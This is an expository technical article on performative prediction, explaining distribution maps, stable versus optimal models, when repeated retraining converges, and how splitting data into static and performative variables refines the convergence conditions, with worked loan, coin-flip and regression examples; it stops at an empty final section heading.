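# Separating performative from static variables in performative prediction

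## How can deploying a model change the data it is judged on?

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. A bank that estimates a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes the predicted default more likely. A navigation service that reports a fast route sends drivers onto it until the route is slow, which makes the prediction wrong. In both cases, deployment makes the new data differ from the training data, so a good score on old data is a poor guide to performance in use. Retraining on the new data produces another model, which changes the data again when it is deployed.

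The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing it, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces the worry about performative forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it forecast, and he concluded that theory and statistics alone could not make such forecasting work. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, gave a partial answer. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome when the forecast ŷ is published. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal at some point, where R(ŷ) = ŷ and the published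 forecast comes true. The argument needs only that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome, and most of the later theory uses some version of that assumption.

### The distribution map

Ordinary supervised learning starts from a fixed distribution of data points z = (x, y). The features x describe a case, such as a loan applicant's age, income and number of open credit lines, and y is the outcome, such as default or repayment. A model has a vector of parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on z. Training means looking for the θ with the lowest average loss.

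*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map, a rule D that assigns to every θ the distribution D(θ) of the data observed after deploying θ. The map is deliberately abstract and does not specify why the data change. For example, applicants may be gaming the bank's model, or a school may be giving extra help to students with low predicted chances of graduating. The map also has no memory, so the same model always induces the same distribution, regardless of what came before it.

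That last simplification assumes that the population has settled before anyone measures it, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Drivers probably settle within hours of a change in route advice, but loan applicants may need years to work out how a new scoring model behaves. Whoever deploys the model also usually doesn't know the map from θ to D(θ) in advance, and learns what D(θ) is only by deploying θ.

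The natural score for a model is its expected loss on the data that it induces, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ).

The parameters θ enter the performative risk PR(θ) twice, once through the loss and once through the distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that there are two ways to make this risk small. One can fit present conditions better, which they call learning, or push the population toward data that are easier to predict, which they call steering. The "decoupled" performative risk DPR(θ, φ) separates the two roles of the parameters. It is the expected loss of a model φ on the data that a possibly different model θ induces, and PR(θ) is the special case DPR(θ, θ).

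### Stable models and optimal models

A model θ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is evaluated on the data that it induces, that is, if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(φ, φ) for every φ. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on the data that θ induces, that is, if DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, φ) for every φ.

Stability matters because, in practice, people deal with shifting data by retraining. They deploy a model θₜ, observe D(θₜ), and take as the next model θₜ₊₁ the φ that minimises DPR(θₜ, φ), a procedure the papers call repeated risk minimization. A stable model is a fixed point of this procedure, so deploying it and retraining gives the same model back.

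Stability is also easier to verify than optimality. One deploys the model, collects data, fits the best model to them and checks whether it beats the deployed one. Optimality has no such check, because one generally cannot tell from one model's data how another model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) compares a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears nothing that contradicts them and learns little about how their ideas would fare elsewhere.

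If D(θ) is the same for every θ, stable and optimal models are the same, and ordinary supervised learning would find them. Otherwise, neither property implies the other.

### When retraining settles down

Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data respond, which is measured using a distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, or earth mover's distance. If two distributions are thought of as piles of earth of equal mass, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is mass times the distance it travels. Formally, W₁(P, Q) is the smallest value of E‖z − z′‖ over all ways of pairing a draw z from P with a draw z′ from Q. If every person's features shift by the same vector v, the distance is the length of v. If a tenth of the population switches a yes-or-no outcome from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, the distance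 is 0.1.

Three constants then carry the theory.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for all θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, applicants respond to a model with parameters θ by shifting the features they control by −εθ. This makes the map from model parameters to data distribution ε-sensitive. If ε is zero, deploying the model doesn't change the data, which is the static case.

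The smoothness β concerns the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which one can think of as the pull that a single data point exerts on the parameters. The loss is β-smooth in the data if moving the point changes the pull at a limited rate:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖ for all z, z′ and θ.

This is a Lipschitz condition, meaning a cap on how fast a function can change, and β is the Lipschitz constant.

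Strong convexity, with constant γ, concerns the shape of the loss as θ varies. It requires the loss to lie above each of its tangents by at least a parabola:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)ᵀ(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

The larger γ is, the more firmly the data pin down the best θ. With γ = 0 the condition is plain convexity.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, the map is ε-sensitive, and ε < γ/β, then exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. (Their version also requires the gradient to be β-Lipschitz in θ; the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner drops this requirement.) If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the average gradient by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least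 γ, the refitted model then changes by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the previous round did.

The theorem assumes that the bank can observe the whole distribution D(θₜ) at each step. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the models eventually enter and stay in a small neighbourhood of the stable model if each round has enough data and ε is below γ/(2β).

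Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y always equals εθ. This loss is convex but not strongly convex, and retraining from any start other than 0 alternates between 1 and −1, however small ε is. If the outcome jumps as θ changes, a stable model may not exist at all. For example, if the loss is (y − θ)² and y is 0 when θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, no model is stable and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

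Jumps of this sort are common. Whenever someone acts on a prediction by comparing it with a cutoff, the response jumps at the cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, which step in when a student's predicted score falls below a cutoff. A student's chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

When the response is strong but continuous, a stable model exists under mild conditions but can be hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding one becomes PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. That makes it at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a linear response, so the difficulty past the threshold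 is in the problem itself, not only in retraining. A penalty on large parameters can raise γ until εβ/γ falls below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues note that it can also remove the equilibria one was looking for.

Farina and Perdomo show that a suitable mixture of models, from which one draws a model at random, can be stable on average with no assumption about D. Their later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), finds such mixtures with far fewer deployments. It also shows that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the mixture's parameters gives a single stable model. Plain retraining of a single model, however, must still meet the condition ε < γ/β.

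Retraining can meet the convergence condition and still produce a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss itself with respect to the data, but L can be so large that the bound is uninformative. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the data is a single point z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The only stable model is θ = 0, and the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². For any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining therefore converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

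### A biased coin

The definitions are easier to hold on to with numbers, and Perdomo and colleagues supply a small example. The task is to predict a coin flip Y, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, from a feature X that is either 1 or −1. The chance of heads is

1/2 + μX + εθX,

where μ is the coin's natural dependence on X and the last term is the influence of the deployed model. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX and pays the squared loss (Y − 1/2 − θX)². Set μ = ε = 0.2.

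Suppose θ is in use and one evaluates some model φ on the resulting flips. Because X² = 1, the expected loss is

DPR(θ, φ) = 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − φ)².

The first two terms measure the coin's randomness, which no forecast can remove. The last term measures how far φ is from the coin's bias. Retraining can reduce only this last term, which it does by setting φ = μ + εθ. The model θ = 0 always predicts one half and does not affect the coin. Starting from this model, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. These three values fall short of the stable value by 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

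To find the optimal model, we set φ = θ before minimising, so the coin's randomness counts as something the model can affect. The performative risk is then 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
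| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable model predicts exactly the bias of the coin it produces. The optimal model is overconfident by almost seven percentage points but has lower risk, because its more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. This is steering in the sense of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in about the simplest setting that allows it.

In this example, the second derivative of the loss in θ is 2X² = 2, so the theorem's constant γ is 2. Changing Y from 0 to 1 changes the gradient by 2, and no other pair of possible data points gives a higher rate of change, so β = 2. The sensitivity is ε because changing θ by δ moves a fraction εδ of the flips from one face to the other. The guaranteed shrinking factor εβ/γ is therefore 0.2, which equals the factor by which the gaps shrank.

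The two values of X are equally common whichever model is deployed, and all of the feedback runs through Y. The theorem's β must still bound the change in the gradient between any two data points, including two that differ in X, although no deployment ever turns one value of X into the other. This stricter requirement makes no difference for the coin. But if a squared-loss regression has an unbounded feature, no finite β exists for the data point as a whole, even if that feature never responds to anything. Miller and colleagues remark in an appendix that such assumptions should be read as applying only to the variables that respond, because one can average over the others. They work this out for one step of one proof and leave the distinction out of most of their main text to keep it readable.

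## What makes a variable static or performative?

Miller and colleagues write each data point as z = (z_s, z_p). The static variables z_s have the same distribution under D(θ) for every model θ, while the deployed model influences the performative variables z_p. For a loan application, z_s might be the applicant's age and z_p the number of credit lines they hold.

The joint distribution of two variables always equals the distribution of one times the conditional distribution of the other. With z_s first, only the second factor depends on the model:

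p_θ(z_s, z_p) = p(z_s) · p_θ(z_p | z_s).

One can picture the bank's data as coming from two draws. The first is an age, drawn from the same distribution p under every model. The second is a number of credit lines, drawn from a distribution that depends on both the age and θ, so replacing the model changes only the second distribution.

A static variable can still change over time, as long as the model isn't the cause. In a stylised election example, Miller and colleagues treat past polling averages as static and let the final vote margin respond to the forecast, because a forecast of a large margin can dissuade people from voting. The polls change from month to month, but they would have changed in the same way under any other forecast. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, call such changes exogenous and study retraining when they occur alongside changes the model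 causes.

The same idea has a causal form. Perdomo and colleagues point out that D(θ) can be read as an interventional distribution, which is the distribution that results from setting the model's parameters to θ and leaving everything else alone. The usual notation for such an intervention is do(θ), and z_s is static if

P(z_s | do(θ)) is the same for every θ.

The variable z_s is static if setting θ has no effect on its distribution. Comparing the data before and after a deployment does not test this, because the distribution can change for other reasons. If a recession starts in the week that the bank switches models, applicants' incomes will fall, but income is still static if it would have fallen by the same amount under the old model.

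The condition applies to z_s as a whole, so checking each variable separately isn't enough. In Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin example, the model raises the chance of heads when X = 1 by exactly as much as it lowers the chance when X = −1. The two values of X are equally common, so heads come up half the time under every model. X and Y therefore each have a fixed distribution, but their joint distribution changes with the model. X = 1 and heads occur together in 35% of flips when θ = 0, and in 37.5% when θ = 0.25. So z_s can contain X or Y but not both. Either choice is valid algebraically, but there is a causal reason to prefer X, since the model affects the coin and not the feature.

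Not every static variable has to go in z_s. Leaving z_s empty recovers the original theory, in which every assumption applies to the whole data point.

### Three ways for part of the data to stay fixed

The split between static and performative variables applies directly when a variable is fixed. But part of the data can stay fixed even when every variable's distribution changes.

One way to separate the static and performative parts of the data is through a fixed conditional distribution. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) analyse two versions in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*. In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the chance of each outcome given the features does not, which gives p_θ(x) · p(y | x). In target shift, more often called label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of features within each class does not,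 which gives p_θ(y) · p(x | y). In both versions only the first factor depends on θ, and neither x nor y has to be static. The classes can also be groups of people. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a benchmark in which deployment changes the proportions of two groups of users but not the data within either group.

A fixed conditional distribution can be rewritten as a static variable. If y depends on x and on random noise u, and the model affects neither u nor how u combines with x, then u is a static variable. Because u is unobserved, this rewriting is more useful in proofs than in working with data.

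The remaining possibility is a fixed share of the population. Lee and Zrnic's model includes the case

(1 − α) · D(θ) + α · P,

where a share α of the data comes from a distribution P that no model affects. In the rest of the data, every variable may respond.

The table shows where the main kinds of performativity fit in this scheme. Strategic features are inputs that people change to get a better prediction.

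| Case | What responds | What stays fixed | Kind of fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated features, outcome unaffected | The strategic features | The outcome and the other features | Variable |
| Manipulated features, outcome follows | The strategic features and, through them, the outcome | The chance of each outcome given all the features | Conditional distribution |
| Changed outcomes | The outcome given the features | The features | Variable |
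| Label shift | The class proportions | The features within each class | Conditional distribution |

The kinds can occur together. In the second row, for example, an applicant's age is a fixed variable as well.

The names for these shifts are easy to confuse. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, use "conditional label shift" for a change in the outcome given the features, which is the third row of the table, not the fourth. Others, including Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, call this change concept shift. One example from Kirev et al. is a placebo effect. Suppose a patient's disease has a 40% chance of progressing, and a pessimistic prognosis closes a tenth of the gap between that chance and certainty. The chance is then 46% for a patient who hears the bad prognosis and still 40% for one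 who hears a good prognosis. The features used to make the prognosis don't change.

### Do the labels change too?

In the economists' theory of public forecasts, only the outcome could respond to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list as one difference from that work that performativity can now appear in the features, the labels or both. The distribution map covers all of these cases, so it leaves open whether people who change their features also change their outcomes. The answer determines whether the outcome y belongs in the static part z_s or the performative part z_p.

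For Kehrenberg and colleagues, whether a variable is static or performative depends on where the labels come from. In a simulation, whoever writes the simulator decides whether the labels change. The most common choice is strategic classification, in which people spend effort or money changing their features to get a better prediction but keep their original labels. After a real deployment, a bank, for example, sees the new features at once but may have to wait years to see who defaults. Until then, it can't tell whether applicants who closed credit lines have become safer borrowers. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying a series of real models and recording the response to each. In most experiments, then, the label y is static because the researchers made it so, and the results are not evidence that real labels stay the same.

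An invented example shows how much depends on the answer. Of 100 applicants, 50 hold few credit lines, and 10 of those applicants will default. The other 50 hold many, and 30 of those applicants will default. The bank starts to penalise applicants for holding credit lines, and 20 typical applicants from the second group close theirs.

If closing a credit line is pure gaming, 12 of the 20 will still default. The total stays at 40, so y is static. But the group with few credit lines now has 70 members and 22 defaults, so its default rate rises from 20% to 31%. If closing credit lines makes people safer, and the 20 now default at the same rate as others with few lines, only 4 will default. The rate in that group stays at 20%, so the conditional distribution of y is fixed, but the total falls to 32.

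These are the first two rows of the table, and researchers disagree on which of them strategic classification assumes. Chen and colleagues describe the classic version as one where changes in the features do not change the true label, but they adopt the other assumption for their own work. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes strategic classification as a setting where the distribution of y given x is stable. Both assumptions can hold at once if credit lines carry no information about default, but then the bank would have no reason to use them.

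A real bank may face both kinds of response. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' version of the loan example, applicants change their payment patterns while the interest rate the bank sets also affects their risk of default. Both the payment patterns and y then belong in z_p. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could deal with the second effect by predicting default for a given interest rate r. If the features were static, this would amount to writing the data as

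p(x) · p_θ(r | x) · p(y | x, r).

The model now affects r, and the outcome y has a fixed distribution given x and r. So which variables respond to the model depends partly on what the bank records. If the bank didn't record r, it would see only that y had changed.

### Hard cases

Young applicants may open and close credit lines more readily than older ones. Age is then static but affects how strongly another variable responds. The factorization allows for this, because p_θ(z_p | z_s) can differ by age, but one can't then simply drop the static variables from the analysis. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) develops a model of this type, in which the share of people in each class is fixed but their features shift by an amount that depends on the class, since people in the favoured class have little reason to change. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative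 Prediction in a Stateful World*, consider groups that acquire information and resources at different rates, so that some can respond to a new classifier sooner than others.

A ratio such as debt to income combines a performative variable, debt, with one that is static at least over short periods, income. Chen and colleagues give the example of an applicant with an income of $6,000, debts of $40,000 and savings of $20,000. The classifier penalises debt more than it rewards savings, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay off half the debt. Income stays the same, but the ratio falls from 6.7 to 3.3, which makes it performative. If the bank also records income, it can keep income in z_s and put the ratio in z_p, but if it stores only the ratio, it loses the static part. Income determines how much a repayment changes the ratio, since the same $20,000 repayment would lower the ratio by only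 0.33 for someone with ten times the income.

Performative variables can also combine into a static one. In the same example, debt and savings both change, but savings minus debt is −$20,000 before and after. If people responded only by paying off debt from savings, this difference would be static. Whether the data has a static part therefore depends on which quantities one chooses to work with, and a change of variables can reveal a static quantity that is not itself a column in the data.

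A variable is harder to classify when individuals change but the distribution does not. Suppose that 50 drivers take the motorway and 50 take the coast road, and that a new navigation model makes the two groups swap. Every driver has changed route, but the distribution of routes is the same. If the routes are coded 0 and 1, the average individual change is 1, while the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is 0. In general, the Wasserstein distance can't exceed the average individual change, because it is the smallest average distance over all pairings of old and new values, including the one that matches each person with their own new value.

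The route is static by Miller and colleagues' definition, which is correct for the performative risk if the data contain only the route. If the data also include where each driver lives, the swap may have changed the joint distribution of home and route, in which case they can't both be in z_s. The definition also misses the changes in individual drivers' routes, which matter for other purposes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss performative power, the largest average change in people's own data that a firm can cause through its choice of action. Because this measure compares each person with themselves, it would count the whole swap.

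A variable that people cannot change can still be performative. Nobody can change their date of birth, but the ages in a bank's data will shift if a new model discourages young people from applying.

Finally, there is the value that a person would have had without the model. The number of credit lines that an applicant would have held if the bank had used no model can't depend on which model it uses, so it is static by construction. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that almost all the distribution maps in the literature have the form

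z = φ(z_base, θ),

where z_base is this original value, with a fixed distribution, and φ is the response. It might seem that this makes the static part as large as one likes. But the bank observes z and not z_base. When it sees an applicant with three credit lines, it can't tell whether they always had three or have just closed two. It could work backwards if it knew φ and if no two original values led to the same observed one, but usually it doesn't know φ.

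Mishler and Dalmasso study the corresponding problem for outcomes. They give each loan applicant two potential outcomes, one with the loan and one without, and assume that deploying a predictor changes only who gets a loan, not the potential outcomes. In their example, applicants with low incomes have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and about 81% with one. If lenders approve 30% of these applicants, about 45% of them will become homeowners. If a new predictor leads lenders to approve 60%, the figure rises to about 61%, although no one's potential outcomes have changed.

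The pair of potential outcomes is therefore static, and the observed outcome is performative. Mishler and Dalmasso propose predicting a potential outcome, such as what would happen without the loan. Under reasonable conditions, this would avoid the feedback and the need to retrain. But each applicant either gets the loan or doesn't, so the data never contain both outcomes for the same person. Estimating the missing outcome requires further assumptions, usually that the records include everything that influences both the lender's decision and the outcome.

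## Which assumptions need to hold only for the performative variables?

The retraining theorem requires βε < γ, where ε is the sensitivity, β the smoothness and γ the curvature of the loss in θ. Miller and colleagues remark that conditions on the data matter only for the variables that respond. This can be checked against Perdomo and colleagues' proof, which uses ε and β in a single step, to bound how much the average gradient changes when the bank deploys a different model.

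### Averaging over the static variables

Let θ and θ′ be two models that the bank might deploy, and let φ be a model to evaluate on the data from each. The gradient gap is

‖E[∇ℓ(z; φ)] − E[∇ℓ(z′; φ)]‖, with z ~ D(θ) and z′ ~ D(θ′).

Perdomo and colleagues use the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem to show that this gap is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. By this theorem, the W₁ distance between two distributions is the largest difference between a function's averages under them, over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. The averages of a function with Lipschitz constant β can therefore differ by at most β times W₁.

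The proof needs only this last inequality, which follows from the definition of W₁. If we pair each draw from one distribution with a draw from the other, the function's values within a pair differ by at most β times the distance between the draws. The function's averages under the two distributions therefore differ by at most β times the average distance between paired draws. W₁ is the smallest such average distance over all pairings.

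With the split, one applies the inequality separately to each group of data points that share a value of z_s. Each group has its own sensitivity ε(z_s) and its own smoothness β(z_s):

W₁(p_θ(z_p | z_s), p_θ′(z_p | z_s)) ≤ ε(z_s)‖θ − θ′‖,

‖∇ℓ((z_s, z_p); φ) − ∇ℓ((z_s, z_p′); φ)‖ ≤ β(z_s)‖z_p − z_p′‖.

Suppose z_s is age. The age distribution is the same under θ and θ′, so the overall change in the gradient is the average, over ages, of the change within each age. We therefore only need to compare 30-year-olds under one model with 30-year-olds under the other. This is the only step that uses the fact that age is static. If the model also changed the mix of ages, the change in the gradient would include an extra term for the change in the weights on each age, and bounding that term would require some limit on how the gradient varies with age.

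Within each age, duality bounds the change by β(z_s)ε(z_s)‖θ − θ′‖. The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, so the whole gap is at most

E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)] · ‖θ − θ′‖.

Miller and colleagues derive this bound inside a proof about when the performative risk is convex, but it fits Perdomo and colleagues' retraining proof equally well. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns after θ. On the data from θ, the average loss is lowest at G(θ) and has curvature at least γ, so its gradient at any other model φ has length at least γ‖φ − G(θ)‖. Now take φ = G(θ′). The average gradient at G(θ′) is zero on the data from θ′ (leaving aside any limits on the parameters), so on the data from θ it can be no longer than the gradient gap. Therefore

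‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)] / γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)] < γ. This condition replaces βε < γ.

The same formula covers a population in which a fixed share α never responds. Let z_s record whether a person belongs to that share. Then ε(z_s) is zero for people in the share, and if β and ε are the same for everyone else, the average is (1 − α)βε. Lee and Zrnic prove directly that retraining contracts by (1 − α)εβ/γ in this case. A ratio that would be 1.5 if everyone responded falls to 0.9 when 40% of people don't, whether or not the bank knows who they are.

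### Strong convexity on average

The curvature step of the proof uses only the average loss, so individual data points need not have any curvature. Lee and Zrnic illustrate this with the loss

½(θ − y)² − xθ²,

where x is 1 or −1 with equal chance under every model and only y given x responds. The second derivative in θ is 1 − 2x, which is −1 when x = 1 and 3 when x = −1. The loss isn't even convex for half of the data, but its average has curvature 1.

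The average curvature must be at least γ on the data resulting from each model the bank might deploy. Static variables help because their contribution to the average never changes. If deployment could raise the share of points with x = 1 from a half to three quarters, the average curvature would fall to zero and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Linear regression is the most important case. With the loss ½(y − θᵀx)², the loss on a single data point curves only in the direction of its feature vector x, so it isn't strongly convex when there are two or more features. Farina and Perdomo note that the average loss is strongly convex if the features have full rank, which means that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. γ is then the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ]. If all the features are static, the bank can estimate γ from old data before it deploys a model. If some are strategic,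 γ depends on how applicants respond to the model. It could fall to zero if, for example, the model had an intercept and every applicant ended up with the same number of credit lines.

### A regression with two feature values

Let a static feature x be 1 or 3 with equal chance, let the loss be ½(y − θx)², and let

y = g(x) + a(x)θ + noise,

where a(x) is the strength of the response in group x. The gradient in θ is −x(y − θx), so changing y by one unit changes it by x, and β(x) = x. The sensitivity ε(x) is the size of a(x). The curvature is x², which averages (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so γ = 5.

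Here one can solve for the retrained model exactly:

θₜ₊₁ = E[x g(x)]/5 + (E[x a(x)]/5) · θₜ.

The table takes g(x) = x, which makes the first term equal to 1. The average response E[a(x)] is 2 in every row.

| a(1) | a(3) | E[β]·E[ε]/γ | E[βε]/γ | Actual factor | Models, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0, 1, 1.8, 2.44, … approaching 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4/5 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … without limit |
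| 3 | 1 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0, 1, 1.6, 1.96, … approaching 2.5 |
| 6 | −2 | 8/5 | 6/5 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, … |

When everyone responds with strength 2, retraining contracts by a factor of 4/5. When a(x) = x, the average response is the same but retraining doesn't contract, because the people who respond most also have the outcomes that affect θ most. A worst-case bound uses the largest β(x), 3, and the overall sensitivity, 2, so it equals 3·2/5 = 6/5 in both cases and doesn't guarantee contraction in either.

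Multiplying separate averages errs in the other direction, giving 4/5 for both and so wrongly certifying the case a(x) = x. The product itself must be averaged. Its average equals the product of the separate averages plus the covariance of β(x) and ε(x), which is 0, 1 and −1 in the first three rows. Separate averages are therefore safe only if people with more influence on the model don't respond more strongly than others.

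Miller and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which the mean of y given x is θx, so that g is zero and a(x) = x. Every model is then stable, because retraining returns whatever model the bank deployed. The product of the averages, divided by γ, is (E[x])²/E[x²], which is below 1 whenever x varies. Using it to test for convergence would wrongly imply that retraining converges to a single stable model.

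The last row shows that the refined condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two groups respond in opposite directions and their effects on θ cancel, so retraining settles after one round. The bound doesn't reflect this cancellation because it averages the lengths of the changes without regard to their directions.

Averaging also relies on all groups sharing one θ. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a model that can choose a separate prediction h(x) for every x, and the average outcome at x is s(x) + b(x)h(x). With squared loss, each round of retraining multiplies the error at x by b(x), so whether the whole model converges depends on the largest |b(x)|.

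The first row of the table behaves differently under such a model. If people respond to their own predictions, which are θx under the shared model, a response of 2θ equals 2h(1) for people with x = 1 and (2/3)h(3) for people with x = 3. With separate predictions, the error at x = 1 would double every round, while the error at x = 3 would shrink by a third. The shared model converges because points with x = 3 have nine times the curvature of points with x = 1, so the weighted average of 2 and 2/3 is 4/5, which is less than 1.

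The flexible model also has an advantage, since Hardt's result holds however deployment changes the distribution of x, provided the same values stay possible. This is because the best separate prediction at each x doesn't depend on how common that x is. So x need not be static, but without a penalty the response must be weak at every x. Hardt also shows that a penalty δh(x)² divides each factor by 1 + δ. With δ = 2, the factors 2 and 2/3 become 2/3 and 2/9, and retraining converges, though generally to a model that is not stable for the original loss.

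### The assumptions about the data, one by one

| Assumption | For the whole data point | With the split |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Limits how far the distribution of z moves | Limits how far the distribution of z_p moves within each group, by ε(z_s) |
| Smoothness | Limits the change in the gradient between any two data points | Limits it between points with the same z_s, by β(z_s) |
| Lipschitz loss | Limits the change in the loss between any two data points | Limits it between points with the same z_s, by L(z_s) |

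Separating the variables helps most with the smoothness assumption. In a squared-loss regression with an unbounded feature x, no single smoothness constant β works for every x. If x is static and only y responds, β can vary with x, and β(x) is the length of x. The theorem then needs only the average of β(x)ε(x) to be less than γ. The loss can even be discontinuous in the static variables z_s. For example, a bank could count errors double on loans above a certain size, provided that loan size is static.

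The gradient must still be smooth in the variables that respond. In all three of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples to convergence, the distribution of the features is the same under every model. One uses a strongly convex loss with a kink, C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², and an outcome y = εθ. If C is large enough, retraining from θ = 2 alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε) forever, however small ε is. Averaging over the features would not prevent this, because the failure occurs entirely in the outcome.

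**Sensitivity** isn't always a weaker assumption when restricted to the performative variables. Suppose x is 0 or 0.1 with equal chance and y is 0 or 1. A new model moves a tenth of the x = 0 group from y = 0 to y = 1, and a tenth of the x = 0.1 group from y = 1 to y = 0. Within each group, the W₁ distance between the old and new distributions of y is 0.1. For the joint distribution it is only 0.01, because moving a tenth of all points by 0.1 in x is enough to turn the old data into the new.

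If the loss ignores x in this example, the average gradient of a squared loss doesn't change, and the original theorem gives a better bound than the refined one. Leaving x out of z_s fixes this, and the theory allows it. One can try several choices of z_s and keep the smallest bound.

Conditioning can also turn a continuous response into a jump. Suppose x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and a school helps every student whose score θx is below 1.5, which changes y from 0 to 1. When θ rises from 1 to 1.01, about 1.5% of students lose the help, so the joint distribution moves by at most about 0.015. But for a student with x = 1.49, y changes completely, and no finite ε(x) exists for that group. The solution is to average before looking for a constant. The proof needs only some κ < γ for which

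E[β(z_s) · W₁(p_θ(z_p | z_s), p_θ′(z_p | z_s))] ≤ κ‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

Cutoffs therefore don't always prevent the retraining theorem from applying. But if many students have exactly the same score, they all cross the cutoff together and the jump remains.

**The Lipschitz constant L of the loss** appears in Perdomo and colleagues' bound of 2Lε/γ on the distance between stable and optimal models, but it plays no part in convergence. Let d be that distance. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss exceeds the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d² because of the loss's curvature. But when each model is evaluated on its own data, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's. Switching between the two models' data changes the optimal model's loss by at most Lεd, so (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd and therefore d ≤ 2Lε/γ. The averaging argument used for the gradient also applies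 to this change in the loss, and the bound becomes 2E[L(z_s)ε(z_s)]/γ.

This helps less than refining β does. For the loss ½(y − θx)², the slope in y is the prediction error, so L(x) is infinite if errors are unbounded, even when x is static. The bound can also be loose when L is finite. In the biased coin example, L is at most 1 for θ between 0 and 1/2, so the bound is 2·1·0.2/2 = 0.2, but the distance between the stable and optimal models is about 0.08.

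All of this assumes the bank sees whole distributions. With finite samples, the static variables don't cancel exactly, because two samples of applicants will differ in age even if the age distribution is fixed. Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample theorem requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the whole data point, including the static variables. The averaging argument alone doesn't remove the static variables' contribution.

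### What the split adds when mixtures can be stable

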